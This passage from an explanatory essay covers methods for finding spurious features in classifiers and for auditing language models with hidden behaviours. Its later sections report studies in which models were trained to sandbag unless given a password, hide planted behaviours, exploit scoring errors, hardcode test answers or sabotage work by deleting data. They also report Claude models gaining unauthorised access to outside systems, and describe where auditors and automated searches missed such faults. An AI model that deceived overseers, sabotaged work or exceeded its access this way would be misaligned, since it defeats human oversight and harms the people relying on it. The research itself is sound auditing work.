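and accepts everything up to that position. With 516 tests, the limit is about 0.0001 for the smallest p-value and 0.0039 for the fortieth. This keeps the expected share of false findings among the accepted ones to 5%. A pattern also had to pass again on the 30% of the data that the researchers had held back.

In the last stage, GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model checked the result. The researchers counted a classifier as relying on the pattern if the probability of the associated label fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant. Removing word overlap between the two sentences lowered the probability of "follows from" by 11 to 15 points. Removing negation from the second sentence lowered the probability of "contradicts" by 8 points.

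Researchers had already documented both biases. Finding them again shows that the procedure works, but it is weaker evidence that the procedure can discover unknown biases, because GPT-4o's training data may have included descriptions of these two.

The pattern with the highest odds ratio, "always" or "every" followed by "never" or "no", failed the last stage for both classifiers. But removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, more than removing either of two patterns that passed for BERT. It had only 27 pairs of original and rewritten examples, compared with 78 and 75 for those two. The researchers estimate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. They interpret the result as a true absence of reliance on the pattern, but the test could easily have missed a real effect.

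### Who calls a pattern spurious?

None of UNMASK's tests checks whether a pattern is irrelevant to the task. GPT-4o makes that judgement at the start, when it is prompted for patterns that aren't logically necessary for the classification. This matters in the researchers' second experiment, on classifiers that detect toxic online comments.

UNMASK again returned ten patterns. Six included words for groups such as Muslims or black people, and together they covered six of the eight identities that the dataset's creators had labelled by hand. Removing these patterns lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 points. The rewriting often removed several patterns at once, so these figures are upper limits on each pattern's effect.

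The largest effect, 67 points, came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". An insult is fair evidence of toxicity, so it isn't a spurious feature in the way that a hospital tag is, and removing every pattern on the list would also remove legitimate evidence. The effect may still reveal a fault in the classifier. A human reviewer checked 50 rewritten comments across the ten patterns and found that 49 kept their correct label, which suggests that the classifier misses hostile comments when they contain no crude words.

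On film reviews, the procedure proposed words such as "excellent" and "terrible", and none of the 13 patterns tested had a significant effect. Ravuru and Srivastava say this is what should happen, because such words are part of the task. But the test doesn't measure whether a word is part of the task. The rewritten reviews had to express the same opinion, so it is more likely that other words still conveyed it.

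The toxicity patterns helped repair the classifier. When the researchers used them to rebalance the data and retrain BERT's last layer, accuracy on the lowest-accuracy group of comments rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. Single words chosen by their correlation with the label, and filtered by the same statistics, raised it to 68.2%. With a different repair method, though, single words did better than UNMASK's patterns, at 69.3% against 66.0%.

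### Searching a model that has no classes

UNMASK needs labels to correlate its patterns with. Many vision-language models, such as CLIP, instead rank images by how well they match a phrase, so there may be no labels and no errors to examine. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, look for unexpected associations in such rankings. One program captions every image in a collection, and a language model extracts the objects and descriptions from the captions. For each item $e$, such as "smiling", the method computes

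$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top}}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e),$$

the item's share among the top-ranked images minus its share in the whole collection. The researchers report items whose difference is clearly not zero when they resample the data 1,000 times, usually with a minimum of 5 percentage points.

Researchers used a model called AIMv2 to search for "person" in FairFace, an image collection that contains only faces. The share of images described as "Asian woman" was 18.7 percentage points higher at the top of the ranking than overall, and the share described as "smiling" was 12.3 points higher. Smiling faces were also over-represented for the query "good".

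The comparison can still be useful when the captioning program makes mistakes. If the program mentions a smile in a share $\alpha$ of the images that contain one and a share $\beta$ of those that don't, the expected difference is $(\alpha - \beta)$ times the true one. Suppose $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and smiles occur in 30% of the top images and 10% of all images. The captions would then mention smiles in 28% of the top images and 16% of all images, so the difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12 but keeps its direction.

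This argument assumes that the error rates are the same throughout the ranking. They may not be, because the captioning program is itself a vision-language model and may have learned similar associations. Parent and colleagues got similar results with three different captioning programs, which reduces this concern, although all three could share a bias.

Fifteen of the associations from FairFace could also be checked on a second collection of faces, and 14 went the same way there, though one of these shrank from 6.1 points to 0.4. This agreement makes it less likely that the associations are quirks of one collection, but a difference in frequency doesn't show that the model relies on a feature. Smiling people may face the camera more often, and the model may be responding to that. The strongest evidence of reliance is for the query "good", where removing the direction for smiling from the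 model's representations returned the share of smiling faces among the top results to about its normal level.

The researchers compared SPELUNKA with four other methods by testing how well the items each method found could predict which images would rank in the top 5%. With 16 items, SPELUNKA had an average AUROC of 0.93. On pictures of jewellery, it did better than the others with 16 items (0.93 against at most 0.80) but worse than three of them with two items (0.56 against 0.59 to 0.63). Its first two items therefore predicted the ranking of those pictures poorly, and an auditor would have had to read further down the list. AUROC also doesn't measure whether an item is spurious, which the researchers leave to human judgement.

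### Reading the weights

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues) introduces BEE, a method that looks for associations in a classifier's weights. CLIP represents images and words in the same space, so the researchers can start a classifier's weights for "fire truck" at CLIP's representation of those words. Training on labelled images then moves the weights, and BEE checks which other words the weights have moved towards.

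The candidates are key phrases from captions of the training images. A language model and a dictionary database remove any that are related to a class, and the method scores each remaining phrase $c$ for class $k$ as

$$s_k(c) = w_k \cdot c - \min_{k'} \left( w_{k'} \cdot c \right),$$

where $w_k$ is the trained weight vector for class $k$. A phrase scores highly if it is close to one class and far from at least one other. The method needs no images in which the association fails, so it can work even if every fire truck in the data comes with firefighters.

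On ImageNet, one of the phrases for "fire truck" was "firemen". To test it, Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 images of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen, and checked them by hand. The classifier recognised the peafowl in every image in the first set but in only 5.3% of the second, and it labelled 93.4% of the second set "fire truck". Ten other ImageNet models, all unrelated to CLIP, also did worse on the second set, with accuracies from 4.6% to 81.5%. This suggests that the association comes largely from the ImageNet data.

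Adding any second object to a picture can lower a classifier's accuracy, so a rise in the specific wrong answer that BEE predicted is better evidence of a spurious feature than a fall in correct answers. Adding shrimp and pasta next to a Bernese mountain dog cut the correct answers from 99.8% to 10.6%, but only 37.2% of the answers changed to "American lobster", the class BEE had linked to shrimp. Most of the other errors must have had another cause, such as the pasta or the different composition of the picture.

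The researchers also applied BEE to written notes on chest X-rays, where it linked the phrase "chest examination" to the label "no finding". When they added the phrase to every note, the share of abnormal cases that the classifier caught fell by about 2%. This effect is much smaller than that of the firemen, but missing an abnormal case is the more dangerous kind of error.

In a further experiment, the researchers removed all waterbirds on land and landbirds on water from a training set, then penalised the classifier for using the phrases that BEE had found. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 43.2% to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% when the penalty used random unrelated phrases. BEE's phrases therefore contained information about what the classifier had learned.

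As with UNMASK, what counts as spurious depends on the filter. BEE's list of spurious words for offensive comments includes "troll" and "hate", which many people would consider legitimate evidence.

### A wide search and many confirmations

| Method | What it reads | What limits the candidates | Who decides that one is spurious | What removes false candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap clustering | The model, through its heatmaps | Places that recur across images | A person who inspects the groups | Editing the images |
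| Sparse autoencoder | A model's internal activity | Features it has learned and labelled correctly | The researcher | Marking the data for the concept and testing again |
| UNMASK | The data, then the model's outputs | Patterns that a short rule can express | The language model that proposes them | Corrected tests, held-back data and rewriting |
| SPELUNKA | The model's ranking of captioned images | Things that the captions mention | A person | Resampling and a minimum difference |
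| BEE | The classifier's weights | Phrases from captions or texts | A language model and a dictionary database | A score cut-off, then generated images for selected phrases |

Each method narrows an open question to a list of features that have names or could be given them, and researchers can then test these one by one. Feature synthesis does the same with generated pictures. Users no longer have to suspect the right feature in advance, but it still has to be on the list.

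Suppose a model relies on eight spurious features, and a search proposes 200 candidates that include five of them. If the tests confirm 90% of the spurious features and wrongly pass 1% of the other candidates, the auditor ends up with about 4.5 spurious features and two false findings. Even perfect tests would confirm only the five that the search proposed. A wider search with 400 candidates might include seven of the eight, giving about 6.3 spurious features and four false findings. The auditor would find more spurious features, but a smaller share of her findings would be correct, and she would have to run twice as many tests.

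Whether a search finds the hospital tag on the knee X-rays depends on the type of search. If the tag is always in the same corner, heatmap clustering has a good chance of finding it. But a captioning program might describe every image only as an X-ray of a knee, and then neither SPELUNKA nor BEE would test the tag.

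## Language models with hidden behaviours, and what an audit must find

An auditor who receives a finished model has to divide her time between testing the features she suspects and searching for others. A short argument suggests that explanations matter mainly for the search:

1. If she suspects a feature, she can usually test it directly, by adding it to some inputs or removing it from others.
2. Her list of suspicions is incomplete.
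3. An explanation is therefore most valuable to her when it reveals something that isn't on the list.

The first premise holds fairly well for language models too. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes AI agents that audit other models. One agent receives a description of a behaviour and writes a test for it. Its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. Another agent, which had to work out a model's hidden goal without knowing what kind of goal to look for, succeeded in 13% of runs. The gap is large, but the tasks differ too much for these figures to measure how much harder discovery is.

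Evidence for the second premise comes from ordinary use. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) at OpenAI had language models read ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and asked them what the assistant had done wrong, without giving them a list of faults to check. In one conversation, the assistant had answered an ambiguous request with a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows, and the user lost data. In another, it had ended eight replies in a row with the same offer of further help, which is harmless once but irritating when repeated.

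### Objections

The first premise includes the word "usually" because some features are hard to add or remove. The engineer can paste a tag into a knee X-ray, but if she suspects that the network uses signs of the patient's age, she can't make the knee look older without also changing the evidence of arthritis. With a language model, she may be able to name a bad behaviour but not the input that triggers it.

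Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, offer a test for that situation. They briefly train the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but let only a small random share $p$ of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in some context should learn to show it everywhere with fewer weights. The measure is

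$$R = \frac{\text{behaviour score after training a share } p \text{ of the weights}}{\text{behaviour score after training all of them}}.$$

With 5% of the weights, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 0.64 for pretending to have run code, which it was known to do after certain prompts. It scored 0.00 for recommending hard drugs and for lashing out at the user, two behaviours that an earlier search had never elicited. The method can thus confirm a behaviour without the trigger, but it doesn't reveal the trigger. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often it misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

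Knowing what kind of fault to look for may also not be enough if someone has built the model to pass the test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train five language models, including two trained to do badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team knew exactly what kind of fault to look for, but after up to 160 person-hours it had classified only one model correctly. It missed one of the two flawed models and flagged all three clean ones, which the first team had given odd habits such as using double negatives.

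In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Training on one worked example of a test question restored the flawed models' full performance, but similar training sometimes raised the clean models' scores too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. Classifiers that read the models' internal activity had correctly indicated deception in a flawed model, though the odd habits also triggered them. So when a direct test fails, examining the model's internals may be worthwhile even for a fault the auditor already suspects.

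Another objection is that software can now run through very long lists. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) named the behaviours they were looking for, wrote yes-or-no criteria for each, and had a program search for prompts that produced them in six open-weight models. They collected over 1,300 patterns. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, replied in Russian to an English question about throwing someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat. The search therefore discovered a trigger that no auditor would have listed. But somebody had to name each behaviour first and define it well, and an early version of the self-harm criteria wrongly counted advice to put ice on the skin.

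Many faults also recur, so an experienced auditor can anticipate them. Backgrounds, hospital tags and negation words are familiar examples by now. Sheahan's results partly support this objection, since most of the faults in the published examples broke rules that OpenAI had already written for its models. OpenAI had a rule about asking for clarification when a request is ambiguous, so it had foreseen the kind of fault, though not the macro. The second premise is therefore weaker for kinds of fault than for particular ones. But an auditor still needs specific requests to test, and can't tell from a rule about ambiguity which of countless ambiguous requests to try.

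The last objection is that finding nothing never proves a model sound. In 2026, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases where its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and disclosed three incidents. The AI-driven search had missed a set of relevant transcripts. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident.

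But testing a list has the same limit, because it leaves unlisted features untested. A search that finds nothing is also evidence if the auditor knows how often the search detects faults. Suppose one model in ten has a fault, and the search never flags a clean model. If the search detects 60% of faults, finding nothing lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 4.3%. If it detects 13%, the chance falls only to 8.8%.

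A weaker form of the argument still holds despite these objections, but it shows only what explanations would be useful for. An auditor might do better at discovering hidden behaviours by talking to the model and reading its answers.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *AuditBench*. They gave the language model Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or becoming steadily peppier during a conversation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it.

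They then trained the models in two ways not to admit the behaviour. In the milder version, the model learned to imitate answers from which another model had removed any confession. The stricter version also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them gave 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a summary of the work that, before the concealment training, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9%. After the stricter version, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

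These behaviours differ from spurious features, which are part of the input. Flattery is a pattern in the model's output and may not depend on any particular input. The researchers also trained the behaviours in directly, whereas a network learns to rely on a hospital tag as a by-product of learning its task.

Some of the behaviours are closer to spurious features, though. The "contextual optimism" models give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally, so a mention of the company changes the output much as a tag does. As with the X-rays, an auditor who suspects this can confirm it, here by sending the same draft with and without the mention and comparing the replies. If she doesn't suspect it, she has no reason to mention Anthropic and may not discover the behaviour.

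### What the investigator knew and what it found

The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers told it that they had planted one specific misaligned behaviour, but not what the behaviour was. They also told it that ordinary refusals, garbled text and the like didn't count. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the auditor submitted up to ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them matched. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. It could always chat with the model and set the model's instructions.

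| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | The model continues many plain-text openings | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | The model writes the user's messages instead of its own | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The model has to continue replies that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | The agent writes each input itself | 34.5–35.0% |
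| Petri | The agent reads summaries of conversations that another auditing program has held with the model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the model's internal activity towards "honest" answers | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time. Without it, the three sampling tools were no better than chat.

The tools most like the explanations in earlier sections read the model's internal activity. One lists sparse autoencoder features, another decodes a middle layer's activity into likely words, and a third, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to describe another model's activity in words. The researchers grouped these three tools with two kinds of steering. On models trained on documents with the milder concealment, the five tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, against 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained on conversations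 with the same concealment, both rates were about 34%. On the models with stricter concealment, the tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone.

How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered more than most of the tools. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations with the stricter concealment, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

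Sparse autoencoders did help with one group of models, which express scepticism about AI regulation when a user brings up specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent found this fault in 1 of 16 runs. A list of features, several of them about AI governance, led the agent to ask about policy, and it succeeded in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 14 using activation oracles, and in 15 using prefilling or text completion with a helper. None of the tools that work on the model's internals helped to find contextual optimism, but user sampling did, because the model generated messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

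### Good evidence that the agent didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools separately from the agent. They collected a fixed set of outputs from each tool and asked a language model either to guess the behaviour from them or to judge whether they pointed towards it. Some tools produced accurate leads in these tests but didn't help the agent, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

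One reason is that the agent often did not use its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never used it. Another is that a tool can distract the agent from better ideas. When it had Petri's summaries to read, the agent questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of these runs it tested ideas taken from the summaries, such as self-preservation. It found a tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a bias about animal welfare in 37, down from 60.

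The agent also misread evidence it already had, much as people did with heatmaps of foxes. Petri's summaries of the increasingly peppy models described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent attributed it to flattery. For models that cheat on programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests, the sparse autoencoder returned a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

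Part of the gap may exist because the researchers tested the sparse autoencoder alone using its output for a single prompt, "What is your goal?", while the agent received output for 50 prompts and had to sort through it. They had also refined the tools on 12 of the 56 models, so the success rates may be somewhat too high.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers report no runs on clean models. The agent was told that a hidden behaviour existed and was encouraged to finish with close to ten plausible candidates, so it might well do the same on a clean model. Even a successful run can leave a developer with one right answer and nine wrong ones, with no indication of which is right.

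### A fault that nobody planted

The study's best evidence that people overlook faults came by accident. As a check on the first version of their models, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for odd behaviour other than the planted kind. The one reproducible oddity was that some models, after finishing a reply, went on to write the user's next message. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts, nearly all of them from models with the stricter concealment training.

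The researchers traced the unexpected behaviour to a mistake in their data: an average of 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. They corrected the data, retrained the models and reran the experiments. Although they had designed the models' intended behaviours themselves, they missed this one until they ran a simple open search, in which a program read ordinary transcripts and looked for anything strange, without access to the models' internals.

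### Audits by people

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had run a similar test with human auditors. They trained a language model to exploit known errors in the system that scores its answers, and to keep this objective secret. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and it failed. Because only one team had such limited access, its failure could reflect the team as much as its access.

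The 13% success rate of Anthropic's investigator agent comes from this same game. Anthropic raised it to 42% by running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings. If each run had an independent 13% chance and someone could always recognise the right answer, four runs would reach 43% ($1 - 0.87^4$), so either the copies tended to make the same mistakes or the pooling often discarded the right answer. Anthropic also says that tools for interpreting the model and for searching its training data were key to the agent's success. Interpretability tools had only modest results in AuditBench, but the agent there couldn't search the training data.

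A newer audit did include clean models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, but didn't train them to hide it. A researcher who audits models professionally, working with an automated agent, distinguished the three from two clean models within two hours. Working alone, the agent exposed only one of the three. It had noticed clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but lost track of those cases when summarising thousands of transcripts, many of which showed some minor misbehaviour.

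The researcher found the missing evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores. A score for generally bizarre behaviour was useful, and an auditor can compute it without having a particular fault in mind. But he knew he was looking for sabotage, so the audit doesn't show how well he would have done without knowing the kind of fault.

### What an audit report should state

If an auditor writes only that she "found no spurious features", a reader can't tell whether she tested two suspicions or searched for a month. The report should keep the two activities apart and say how well the search works. For the network that grades knee X-rays, it might include the following (the figures are invented):

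| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Which features she tested by name, with each result | Pasting in a hospital tag changed 88% of predictions; pasting in a ruler changed 1% |
| What open search she did, and what she knew beforehand | She grouped heatmaps of 5,000 X-rays from one hospital and spent a day inspecting the groups, with no list of features |
| How often the same search finds planted faults, by type | 14 of 20 tags in a fixed corner, 1 of 20 blurs |
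| How often it flags clean models | 3 of 30 |

To fill in the last two rows, a colleague has to prepare the models and keep the auditor from knowing which are flawed. The results need to be separate for each type of fault, because an average can hide a type that the search mostly misses. In this example, the search finds 15 of 40 planted faults overall but is nearly useless for blur. AuditBench's 58.0% similarly combines success rates of over 80% and about 31%.

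The number of clean models also matters, because without it a reader can't judge how much to trust a flag when most models are clean. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor flagged neither of two benign models, but an auditor who wrongly flags half of all clean models would also clear both a quarter of the time. To rule out a false-alarm rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence, an auditor would need to examine 29 clean models and flag none.

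The report should also describe how her colleague planted the faults. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that faults planted by narrow training, as theirs were, may leave clearer traces in a model than faults that emerge more diffusely. If so, the success rate on planted faults is higher than the chance of finding a natural one.
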